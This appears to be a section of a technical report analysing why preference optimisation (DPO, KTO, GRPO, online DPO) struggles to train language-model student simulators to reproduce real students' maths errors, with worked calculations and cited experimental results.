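Scarlatos and colleagues note that no method could score 1 on their metrics, because students behave partly at random, and that the true ceiling is unclear. Repeated answers would give an estimate of that ceiling. Suppose that a student who gets a certain turn wrong makes each possible mistake $i$ with probability $q_i$, given everything a model could learn in advance. The best prediction is the most likely mistake, so the ceiling for that turn is $\max_i q_i$. If the student could face the turn twice, with no memory of the first attempt, and got it wrong both times, the chance of the same mistake would be $A=\sum_i q_i^2$. The two quantities satisfy

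$$A\;\le\;\max_i q_i\;\le\;\sqrt{A}.$$

If students repeated the same mistake 25 per cent of the time, the ceiling would be between 25 and 50 per cent, and the current models would have plenty of room to improve. If they repeated it 1 per cent of the time, the ceiling would be at most 10 per cent, and more successes in the training pairs could hardly help.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) studied language models that simulate survey respondents, using data from people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2 per cent of the remaining variance was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. The language model's predictions accounted for only 5.3 per cent of that variance. A simple regression on the same personal records accounted for 15.4 per cent, although it also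 learned from other people's answers to the question. So most of the variance the language model missed was predictable in principle, and the records contained some information that it had not used.

The same may not be true of maths mistakes. A tutor also normally corrects a mistake before the student can repeat it, so a comparable experiment would need two equivalent questions with no help in between.

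### A pull towards correct answers

In the history dataset, 57 per cent of the student turns with a right-or-wrong label are right. If a model cannot tell who will make a mistake, this majority affects which reply earns more reward on average. Suppose that the student is right with probability $c$, and that a wrong student makes the most common mistake with probability $m$. Counting only Correctness and Errors, with equal weight, a correct reply earns $c$ on average, while the most common mistake earns $(1-c)(1+m)$. The correct reply is the better choice when

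$$c>\frac{1+m}{2+m}.$$

With $m=0.2$, the threshold is 0.545. The dataset's average of 0.57 is above this, so the model does best to answer correctly. The average reward can therefore discourage mistakes even when the training pairs contain many of them. Better information would help the model identify the turns where $c$ is low.

Language models also tend to solve the problem themselves. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) prompted seven models to act as a student who had given a wrong answer, then gave them feedback that addressed the student's misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. On questions from Eedi, the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS switched to the correct answer 97, 95 and 97 per cent of the time respectively, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so 66, 59 and 51 per cent of the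 time. In general, the better a model was at finding the answer without guidance, the less its response depended on what the feedback said.

Do and colleagues then trained two models to switch only when the feedback addressed the misconception. SFT on synthetic examples helped considerably, but DPO usually changed little after that, even though every pair had a judge-verified success as the chosen reply and the SFT model's own failure as the rejected one. This is evidence that a good supply of successes is not enough for DPO to work. However, SFT had already used the same successes, so there may have been less left for DPO to teach.

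To separate this pull from sparsity, researchers could split the Errors score into two parts. On turns where the real student was wrong,

$$P(\text{same mistake})=P(\text{reply is wrong})\times P(\text{same mistake}\mid\text{reply is wrong}).$$

A pull towards correct answers would lower the first factor during DPO. If the first factor stayed level and the second remained low, the model would be making mistakes often enough, but they would be the wrong ones, which a shortage of successes could explain. One small piece of evidence against a strong pull is that when Scarlatos and colleagues rewarded only Correctness, matched errors numbered about 9 of 178 both before and after training.

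### Judge errors and greedy decoding

The judge's false matches could make up a large share of the apparent successes in the training pairs. If 6.6 per cent of candidates repeat the student's error, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the others, about a quarter of the candidates it accepts will be false matches. If it accepts 5 per cent of the others, nearly half will be. Drawing more samples would not change these proportions.

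People also find errors difficult to classify. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, three annotators agreed with each other on the type, stage and cause of an error at kappa values of 0.66 to 0.73, and the judge agreed with their majority at 0.60 to 0.69. Researchers could find out how much this matters by having people check the pairs that contain a supposed success, then training on the same number of verified pairs. If the Errors score rose, bad labels would be part of the problem, since the number of successes would not have increased.

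Greedy decoding may also have hidden an improvement. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that it makes the simulated replies too short, because 62 per cent of the real student turns have three words or fewer. It may also favour common answers over an individual student's mistake. A fairer test would compare the probability of the recorded mistake, or the success rate across random samples, before and after DPO. If these rose while the greedy score stayed the same, DPO would have worked to some extent. However, the full system in *Who Am I?* also used greedy decoding and still reached 0.149, so greedy decoding does not make improvement impossible.

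### Measuring sparsity directly

The simplest test of sparsity is to sample 4, 32 and 256 candidates on each training turn where the student was wrong, and count the turns with at least one success. If the success rate were 6.6 per cent on every turn, the share of turns with a success would rise from 24 per cent with 4 candidates to nearly 100 per cent with 256. If the rate were 20 per cent on a third of the turns and zero on the rest, the share would start at about 20 per cent and level off at 33. A steep rise would mean that successes are rare but that more sampling could supply them. If the share levelled off early, that would mean the model almost never produces most of the students' errors.

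However, a steep rise would not rule out missing information. If a question has dozens of plausible wrong answers and the model gives each a probability of 1 per cent, the student's answer has a 92 per cent chance of appearing among 256 samples. The model still has no basis for choosing it over the others. Training on that success might teach the model what this student said on this turn, but not how to predict the next student's answer.

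Measuring the change from SFT to DPO on both the dialogues that supplied the preference pairs and dialogues with new students would therefore help distinguish the two explanations. If the pairs contained too few successes, Errors should hardly improve on either set. If the model learned from the successes but lacked the information to predict new mistakes, Errors should improve only on the first set.

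Ahn and colleagues found the second pattern in a model of survey answers. After SFT, its predictions accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance between people on studies from its training set, but only 0.7 per cent on new studies. With preference optimisation, the figures were 3.7 and 1.8 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained on any of these studies, accounted for 1.5 and 1.8 per cent. Making the same comparison for the simulated students would require no further training, because the SFT and DPO models already exist.

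## Can better pairs be built without changing the algorithm?

If too few training pairs contain the student's error, the most direct remedy is to add more examples of it to the data and leave DPO unchanged. These examples can come from further sampling, the recorded dialogues, another model or a program that calculates wrong answers. Filtering and reweighting can make better use of the existing examples but don't add new ones.

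### Sampling more candidates

A developer can use the recordings to identify the turns where the student was wrong before sampling, then sample more candidates for those turns alone. The DPO data of Scarlatos and colleagues contains 300 to 425 such turns, so sampling 34 candidates for each would require about 10,000 to 14,500 judgments, which is feasible.

However, sampling more candidates does not by itself raise the share of pairs that contrast a success with a failure. If the success rate is $p$ and the developer keeps every pair, that share is $2p(1-p)$ for any number of candidates. With $p=0.066$, it is 12.3 per cent of the pairs from wrong turns, whether the developer samples 4 candidates or 34. With more candidates, more turns will have at least one success, but the developer also needs a pairing rule that favours pairs with one success and one failure.

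Sampling more candidates also gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong reply. Suppose the SFT model never produces the student's error on a certain turn, and the judge wrongly accepts 2 per cent of other replies. The chance of at least one false success is 8 per cent with 4 candidates and 50 per cent with 34. A developer who samples until something passes will therefore get many false successes on the turns where the model is least able to produce a real one. Judging each accepted reply a second time would help if the judge's mistakes were random, but not if it consistently misjudged certain replies.

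### Recorded turns as chosen replies

The developer already has the recorded turn, which always contains the student's actual mistake. The turn also does not need to be one the SFT model would sample, because DPO directly raises the probability of the chosen reply, as SFT would.

An early method of this kind is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The current model writes a reply to each prompt in the SFT dataset, and each pair consists of the recorded reply as chosen and the model's reply as rejected. Training uses a loss of the same form as DPO's, with the current model as the reference. The new model then writes the rejected replies for the next round. The method needs no judge or preference labels, and the model has nothing left to learn from it once its replies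 follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.

Pan and colleagues point out that when the rejected replies come from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the ideal DPO policy is the distribution of the chosen replies. With a smaller $\beta$, the ideal policy is further from the reference model than that distribution is. The example below uses invented probabilities for the question $-3-5$.

| Reply | Real students | SFT model | Ideal policy, $\beta=1$ | Ideal policy, $\beta=0.1$ |
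|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 10% | 5% | 10% | 98.9% |
| "-8" | 57% | 60% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All others | 33% | 35% | 33% | 0.4% |

The SFT model gives "2" half as often as real students do. With $\beta=0.1$, the correction for that factor of two becomes a factor of $2^{10}$, so the ideal simulated student makes this mistake almost every time. A short run would stop well before that point, but the model's Errors score could still rise simply because it makes common mistakes too often. Researchers should therefore also check how often the trained model errs on turns the real student got right.

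Another risk is that DPO learns a difference in style instead of the students' mistakes. Suppose the chosen reply is "i think 2" and the rejected one is "-8". They differ in the answer, but also in the words "i think". If real students generally write more than the model does, the difference in length recurs across thousands of pairs, while the mistake changes from turn to turn. DPO can then lower its loss just by making replies longer. The risk is smaller when the model has already learned the students' style through SFT, and a developer can reduce it further by matching the two replies in length.

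It is also unclear how much this kind of training adds to SFT. Pan and colleagues tested a version of DPO with fixed, high-quality chosen replies and rejected replies from the current model. By their analysis, it should behave much like further SFT on the chosen replies, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for reply length, DPO scored 19.0 per cent and further SFT 18.7 per cent with one dataset. With a larger dataset, the scores were 37.6 and 35.8 per cent.

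*Who Am I?* paired recorded turns with replies written from mismatched profiles. Its DPO stage raised the Errors score on one split of the data, but further SFT on the turns where students were wrong might have done the same. The paper does not compare the two.

### What StudentSim shows about recorded answers

Yang and colleagues took a simpler approach with StudentSim, which learns recorded answers through SFT alone. Because this requires no preference pairs, it avoids the shortage of successes, but the published scores give little information about how often the simulators reproduce mistakes.

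In maths, 70.6 per cent of the students' answers in the test were correct, so a program that always picked the right answer would have beaten the simulators' 63.8 per cent without reproducing a single mistake. Their overall score fits very different success rates on the wrong answers:

| Assumed match rate when the student was right | Implied match rate when the student was wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
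| 80% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% |

Yang and colleagues do not report the two rates separately. For English essays, they compared how often the student and the simulator made errors of seven types, such as misspellings and grammar mistakes. StudentSim scored 0.562 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.514, where 1 is a perfect match. A simulator can score well by misspelling the right number of words, even if the student never misspelled those words. The chess result is more informative about individual behaviour because the simulator had to predict the exact move, but it also combines good moves with blunders.

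The study offers evidence that varied examples help more than repeated ones. For three chess players, Yang and colleagues replaced the 100,000 records from 100 players used in the first training stage with 1,000 records from the individual player, each repeated 100 times. The number of updates stayed the same, and both versions then had the same second stage on the player's own records. Accuracy was 51.3 per cent with the varied records and 46.0 per cent with the repeated ones, and was lower with repetition for all three players. A developer with only 70 to 100 turns that contain a success has reason to look for more of them before training repeatedly on the same few.

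### Do better chosen replies make DPO work better?

Pan and colleagues found that the chosen reply affected general quality much more than the rejected one did. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and used a reward model to rank five replies to each prompt. They then varied one reply in the pair and kept the other fixed. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In each row, the varied reply improves from left to right.

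| Dataset and varied reply | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, chosen | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| UltraFeedback, rejected | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| Open Assistant 2, chosen | 15.2 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20.9 |
| Open Assistant 2, rejected | 20.9 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.6 |

The SFT model scored 12.7. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen reply raised the result by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected reply moved it by at most 2.9.

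Improving the chosen reply usually also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues ran a further test to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen replies while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while keeping the chosen replies identical added only 0.8 to 1.4.

Poor chosen replies could also make a model worse. Training the SFT model on the lowest tier of chosen replies from Open Assistant 2 lowered its score on a test of following precise instructions from 74.3 to 66.5. A similar problem could arise when a simulated student trains on pairs whose chosen reply merely has better wording than the rejected one.

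These results support taking successful replies from outside the SFT model, but the model's own replies were still useful as rejected ones. When the chosen replies were good, replacing 10 per cent of the data with pairs whose rejected replies came from the SFT model raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4. With poor chosen replies, the same change raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7.

The finding about rejected replies may not apply to students' mistakes, because Pan and colleagues ranked all replies on a single scale of quality. For a simulated student, what the model learns from a pair depends on the rejected reply. Preferring "2" to "idk" encourages the model to attempt an answer, and preferring "2" to "-8" encourages it to make a mistake. Only a pair of two mistakes, such as "2" and "8", teaches it which mistake to make.

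### When better replies do not help

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found limits to this remedy on hard prompts. They sampled ten replies to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked the prompts by average reward, counting those with the lowest averages as the hardest. They then ran DPO separately on the hardest quarter and on an equal number of easier prompts, pairing the best of five samples with the worst for each prompt. The table again gives length-adjusted win rates.

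| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT version | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The hard prompts still improved every model, but two of the three gained less from them. Llama 3.1, the strongest model, showed no clear difference.

Xiao and colleagues then tried to improve the chosen replies for the hardest prompts. With Tülu 3 and the full set of prompts, ordinary DPO reached 34.4 per cent. Taking the chosen reply from 20 samples instead of 5 gave 33.6 per cent when done for the hardest 20 per cent of prompts, and 33.2 per cent for the hardest 40 per cent. Taking it from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 34.4 and 26.1 per cent respectively. In the last case, the trained model's replies also became about a quarter longer. This may be the giveaway problem,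 since a consistent difference in style between the two models could have been easier to learn than whatever made the larger model's answers better.

Dropping hard prompts worked better. Tülu 3 reached 36.9 without the hardest 30 per cent of prompts, compared with 33.5 when the researchers dropped the same number at random. Mistral reached 31.0 without its hardest half, compared with 29.2 on the full set. These gains are modest for a benchmark of 805 questions, and the best cut-off is uncertain. In one version of the paper, dropping more than 30 per cent made results worse, but another version recommends keeping only the easiest 30 per cent.

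This finding leaves open how to handle students' errors. Xiao and colleagues measured general quality, and a model can learn aspects of that, such as clear structure or a helpful tone, on easy prompts and then apply them to hard ones. But a simulated student cannot learn to repeat mistakes from turns on which students made none. Pruning by average reward would probably remove many of the turns it needs, because every candidate that fails to match the error has a zero averaged into its reward.

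The developer could still try a narrower form of pruning, dropping only the pairs from turns where the student was wrong and no candidate repeated the error. This would remove updates that favour one failure over another, so it might prevent a fall in the Errors score. It would add no successes, so there is little reason to expect the score to rise.

The failure of the 70-billion-parameter model's replies is also only weak evidence against outside replies in general. That model answered the prompts better, but a stronger model is not necessarily better at guessing what a student will get wrong. For this criterion, a useful source needs information about the mistake, which the recorded turn provides.

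### Synthetic mistakes

A language model given the recorded answer can write more replies containing it, such as "is it 2?" or "2 i think". Training on these variants with DPO shows the same mistake in several wordings, so no single wording identifies the chosen reply. The variants add no information about which mistake the student would make.

Another option is to edit the SFT model's own reply. Changing "i think -8" to "i think 2" gives a pair that differs only in the mistake. Pan and colleagues mention earlier work in which a separate model polishes the current model's replies to produce the chosen ones. For a simulated student, the editing would need to introduce the kind of mistake that student would make. Editing removes the difference in style but makes the two replies very similar, and Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs with highly similar internal representations can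 make the chosen reply less likely. A mixture of edited and recorded replies may be safer than edited replies alone.

Programs can generate mistakes on new questions. MalruleLib, which *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes as its closest predecessor, represents documented misconceptions as executable procedures that produce the matching wrong steps. A developer can run each procedure on as many questions as they want, without a judge to check that the answer fits the misconception.

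It is hard to infer the procedure a student used from a single answer. A student who answers 2 to $-3-5$ may have read the second minus sign as a plus, giving $-3+5=2$. Another may have ignored the signs and subtracted the smaller number from the larger, giving $5-3=2$. On $-9-2$, the first student would answer $-7$ and the second 7. If the developer picks the wrong procedure, every new example will contain a mistake the student would not make. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* addresses this by generating varied lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer. Misread digits and guesses are even harder to reproduce because they follow no procedure that a program could apply to other problems.

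Prompted models could also supply candidates. Jiang and colleagues ran their predict-then-write method on a 397-billion-parameter model, retrying when a reply did not fit the prediction. For a problem about the average speed of a walk of 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and back at 15, their system predicted that a student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5 instead of 12. The student did get the question wrong, but the dataset records only whether an answer was right, so nobody can tell whether the student made the predicted mistake.

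If every candidate independently had the method's 31.5 per cent success rate on real tutoring dialogues, four candidates would give a contrast on 77 per cent of wrong turns, compared with 24 per cent for the 8B SFT model. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the 31.5 per cent comes from a looser test for a match, some turns are harder than others, and Jiang and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes repeated replies similar. No one has yet published an experiment that trains a student simulator with DPO on replies from this system.

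A judge can filter synthetic replies, but the share it rejects is a poor guide to their quality. Do and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write the successes and to judge them. It rejected 0.2 per cent for rule-based arithmetic errors but 14.6 per cent for the finer misconceptions on Eedi. A model that judges its own replies may accept those that contain its own misunderstandings.

The number of synthetic pairs can also be very small. *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026) describes a simulated student for training teachers. The researchers had a language model criticise and revise its own replies, then used the resulting 150 preference pairs to train GPT-4.1 with DPO so that its replies would fit a student's profile, stay consistent and sound natural. So few pairs may be enough to adjust tone, but they are unlikely to cover the range of mistakes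 in a thousand tutoring dialogues.

Any method that adds mistakes also needs examples from turns where the student was right. Otherwise the model can lower its loss by making mistakes everywhere.

### Filtering and reweighting pairs

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing pairs whose chosen reply is no longer good enough to learn from. Before each pass through the data, the current model writes one new reply to every prompt. If a reward model scores the new reply above the chosen one, the pair is dropped for the rest of training. The model does not train on the new replies.

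Morimura and colleagues tested filtered DPO on public dialogue datasets in which a quarter of the replies were the original ones and the SFT model had written the rest. GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those of the SFT model. On helpfulness, ordinary DPO won 54.3 per cent of comparisons and filtered DPO won 62.8 per cent. On harmlessness, the figures were 89.1 and 94.4 per cent. The model had 2.8 billion parameters, and they note that results may differ for larger ones.

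Filtering might help the simulated students slightly. For a pair of random candidates, a third sample from the same model has about a one in three chance of scoring higher than both, or somewhat less after the minimum-gap rule. The first round of filtering could therefore remove up to a third of the ordinary pairs. It would remove few pairs whose chosen reply is a success, because a new reply can rarely outscore a success unless it also repeats the student's error. If such pairs were 5 per cent of the data before filtering, they would be about 7 per cent afterwards.

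Filtered DPO also discards successful replies. If the new reply repeats the student's error and the old chosen reply does not, the method drops both the pair and the new reply. When replies rarely meet a criterion, it would make more sense to use the new reply as the chosen one. Morimura and colleagues mention replacing data as a possible extension.

Reweighting keeps all the pairs but gives more influence to those that contrast a success with a failure. By the earlier estimate, the 8B training set had 220 to 310 such pairs among 4,998. Each would have to count about 15 to 22 times as much as an ordinary pair for them to make up half the total weight. This would stop wording and dialogue act from dominating the updates, but it would also magnify every false success by the same factor and increase the risk of memorising a small number of turns.

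The extra weight on Errors has to apply to the pair's loss. Raising it in the average reward would achieve much less, because a candidate that repeats the error usually has the higher reward already. DPO ignores the size of the difference, so most of these pairs would stay the same.

### Learning from labels without pairs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not need two replies to the same context. It uses single replies with a label of good or bad, and in that sense it changes the loss as well as the data. With the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ from DPO, the losses are

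$$\ell_{\text{good}}=w_g\big[1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta-z)\big],\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=w_b\big[1-\sigma(z-\hat r_\theta)\big].$$

The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training pushes the rewards of good replies above $z$ and those of bad replies below it. The weights $w_g$ and $w_b$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad replies, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the two groups roughly equal total influence. They report that KTO could match DPO with up to 90 per cent fewer good examples.

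For the simulated students, KTO would make more candidates usable on the Errors criterion. When all four candidates fail, DPO has no contrast to learn from, but KTO can still use each one as a bad example. Successes on some turns can also balance failures on others. At a success rate of 6.6 per cent, there are about 14 failures for every success, so each success would need about 14 times the weight of a failure.

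KTO can tolerate an imbalance between successes and failures, but it does not supply the missing replies. The 300 to 425 wrong turns would still yield only about 80 to 110 sampled successes. On turns without a sampled success, KTO would lower the probability of the failed replies without indicating what should replace them. Any false successes would also receive the higher weight given to successes.

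Adding the recorded turns as good examples would help more. The total would rise to roughly 380 to 540 examples, with about three failures for every good one, and the developer would not have to find a suitable rejected reply for each recorded turn. A difference in style could still reveal the label, because most of the good replies would come from students and all the bad ones from the model.

KTO also makes smaller updates for replies whose implicit reward is far above or below the reference point. This can protect the model from some false labels, since a reply labelled good that conflicts with the rest of the data gradually loses influence. But updates for a real student's unexpected mistakes may shrink in the same way, so the simulated student could miss some of the errors it most needs to learn.

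## Does sampling during training solve the problem?

Sampling during training can help a model that already produces some successful replies, because its samples include more successes as it improves. It helps little if the model almost never succeeds, because online methods train on the model's own replies. If all of them fail, the model learns no more about the criterion than it would from offline DPO.

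### Iterative and online DPO

Iterative DPO repeats the offline procedure several times. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a standard version:

1. Run DPO on the current set of pairs, with the model from the previous round as both starting point and reference model.
2. Sample new replies from the resulting model and score them.
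3. Form new pairs from these replies and go back to step 1.

Online DPO makes the rounds much shorter. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses a version in which the current model generates two replies to one context. The algorithm receives their rewards, adds the pair to all the earlier ones and minimises the DPO loss again.

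The choice of reference model matters when there are many rounds. In the earlier two-reply example with $\beta=1$, the better reply started at a probability of 0.2 and the ideal policy raised it to 0.405. If each round's ideal policy becomes the next reference model, the probability rises to 0.649 after two rounds and 0.834 after three. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* notes that a policy updated this way eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring reply, and recommends keeping the original SFT model as the reference throughout. A simulated student that always gave the highest-scoring reply would be a poor model of real students, even with a higher average reward.

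### GRPO and a group of four rewards

GRPO works with groups of replies instead of pairs. For each context, it samples $G$ replies from the current policy, scores them and calculates an advantage for each one:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Leaving aside a KL penalty and a limit on large changes, the update then minimises

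$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Replies with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. The model then writes new groups and the process repeats.

The table applies this to the turn where the tutor asked for $-3-5$ and the student answered 2. The last row uses the average scores from the original worked example, whose candidates were "8", "i think -8", "-8" and "idk".

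| Reward | Four rewards | Four advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, no success | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Errors, one success | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Errors, four successes | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average of seven metrics, no success on Errors | 0.543, 0.493, 0.369, 0.353 | 1.28, 0.66, −0.87, −1.07 |

With one success, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$. With no successes, every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. A KL penalty could still move the policy, but only back towards the reference model.

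The last row shows what could happen if a developer replaced DPO with GRPO but kept the average reward. No reply in that row repeats the student's error, but the update is about as large as for a group with a success, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. As in DPO, the update makes the correct answer "i think -8" more likely, so turns with no successes still train other properties.

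Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. Such a mixed group is as likely as a contrast among the same number of offline samples. At the 8B student model's success rate of 6.6 per cent, a group of four replies has a 24 per cent chance of being mixed, so GRPO would begin with the same shortage of contrasts as DPO.

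Some versions of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the signal also depends on the success rate. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) measures this size by the mean squared advantage, which is $p(1-p)$ for an all-or-nothing reward with success rate $p$. It peaks at 0.25 when half the replies succeed and is only 0.062 at a success rate of 6.6 per cent.

### Starting from a low or a near-zero success rate

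A simple calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose that a round of training doubles the odds of success if every group is mixed, and multiplies them by $2^m$ if only a share $m$ is mixed. With four replies per group and the same success rate on every turn, two models would develop as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the start | 6.6% | 0.05% |
| Mixed groups at the start | 24% | 0.2% |
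| Success rate after 5 rounds | 18% | 0.0503% |
| Success rate after 10 rounds | 75% | 0.0507% |

Model A's improvement accelerates because each gain increases the share of mixed groups. Model B would need about 700 rounds to reach model A's starting point. The doubling rule is invented and real training would probably be slower, but the difference between the models does not depend on the exact rule.

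Judge errors make the problem worse for model B. With 400 turns and four replies to each, a round would contain 0.8 real successes on average. If the judge wrongly accepted 2 per cent of failures, it would add about 32 false successes. A model trained offline would learn from those mistakes once, whereas a model trained online would go on to produce more of the wrongly accepted replies and sample them again.

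Model A's results are also optimistic because they are based on an equal success rate for every turn. If all the successes behind the 6.6 per cent average came from a third of the turns, the other turns would improve only if what the model learned carried over to them.

Liao and colleagues found some evidence of this in mathematics by measuring the share of training problems for which a model never sampled a correct solution. "With hints" refers to their own method, which gives the model clues about problems it can't solve.

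| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.8% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

GRPO made many problems solvable that had been out of reach, assuming the untrained models had as many attempts as the trained ones. The strongest model, Qwen3, went on to solve nearly all of these, while the weakest never solved two in five. But when Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3 only on 4,500 extremely hard problems, without hints and with 32 attempts at each, its accuracy rose slightly and then declined. They attribute this to overfitting to the few problems it could solve.

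*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This fits the idea that such problems hold training back, but it is weak evidence of cause, because a better model would fail on fewer problems anyway.

### What theory says about coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, set out to explain why online reinforcement learning often does better than DPO even when both start from the same preference data. Their answer depends on coverage, which they measure by comparing a policy $\pi$ with the distribution $\mu$ that supplied the replies. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy,

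$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

A policy could put all its probability on a single reply, so the condition requires $\mu$ to give every possible reply a probability of at least $1/C$. With $C=1{,}000$, every possible reply, including nonsense, would have to appear at least once per thousand samples on average, which is far from true of language models.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, because its loss does not constrain replies outside the data, so the policy may shift probability to bad ones. Online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies close to the reference model, because it samples from the current policy and can therefore measure and penalise that policy's distance from the reference model. This is a good explanation of why online training is better at avoiding bad replies that the data never included, but it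 does not explain how a model would find a rare good reply, such as one particular student's mistake.

Foster and colleagues address that question with a narrower measure, the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The ratio $C_{\text{cov}}$ compares only the best policy $\pi^*$ with the reference model, and is roughly the number of replies that must be drawn for a high reward to appear by chance. For an all-or-nothing reward with $\beta=0.1$, it is about 15 when the success rate is 6.6 per cent and about 1,800 when the success rate is 0.05 per cent. Up to a limit set by $\beta$, online DPO needs at least on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ scored replies in the worst case. Online DPO samples from the current policy without deliberately exploring unusual replies, so at the start it relies on good replies appearing by chance, as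 offline DPO does.

The advantage of online training comes later. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives bounds for both methods in a simplified model, in which a reply's log probability depends linearly on a fixed set of features. Both need about $C$ samples before they can learn anything, where $C$ is a related measure of coverage. To bring the remaining error down to $\varepsilon$, offline DPO then needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Online DPO needs on the order of the larger of

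$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon},$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the SFT model. If $C=1{,}000$, $R=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and we ignore constant factors, offline DPO needs about 100,000 samples and online DPO about 3,700. The saving is large because the first batch moves the model closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. But neither method can start with far fewer than 1,000.

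Kim and colleagues also prove that iterative DPO converges in a model where each reply is a single number and the reward falls with the squared distance from the right answer. They use a graded reward and assume that the data in every round cover all possible replies, but neither condition holds for the Errors criterion.

### Offline and online DPO in general chat

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* includes a direct comparison on general chat. The researchers started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct and used a reward model to compare two replies to each UltraFeedback prompt. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

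| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

Online DPO overtook offline DPO only in the second round, when it began training on replies from an improved model. In results averaged over five runs on a summarisation task, offline DPO stopped improving early and declined after its first pass through the data, while online DPO kept improving.

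Kim and colleagues found smaller gains from iterative DPO. They first trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 on pairs whose chosen replies were the best of several samples from that model. They then took new chosen replies from the trained model and ran DPO again. The second model's replies beat the first model's in 52.1 per cent of comparisons. Because the second model also had an extra round of training, even this small advantage may not come entirely from the new samples.

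These results support sampling again once a model has begun to improve. But they come from general chat, where rewards are graded, so they don't show that sampling again helps when nearly all replies receive the same score.

### What to do when every sample fails

The simplest response to a group with equal rewards is dynamic sampling, which discards the group and samples another context. For the 8B student model, getting one group with unequal rewards would take about four groups of four replies. At a success rate of 0.05 per cent, it would take about 500. Dynamic sampling fills each update with useful comparisons but, as Liao and colleagues note, it shifts training towards easier problems. For a simulated student, these would be the mistakes the model can already predict.

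A developer can also reuse the successes that do appear. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a method that drops groups with equal rewards, stores replies from the others and gives priority to those with the largest advantages. In a group with one success and three failures, the success's advantage is three times the size of each failure's, so the success gets higher priority. This makes better use of rare successes, but the store stays empty until the model produces one.

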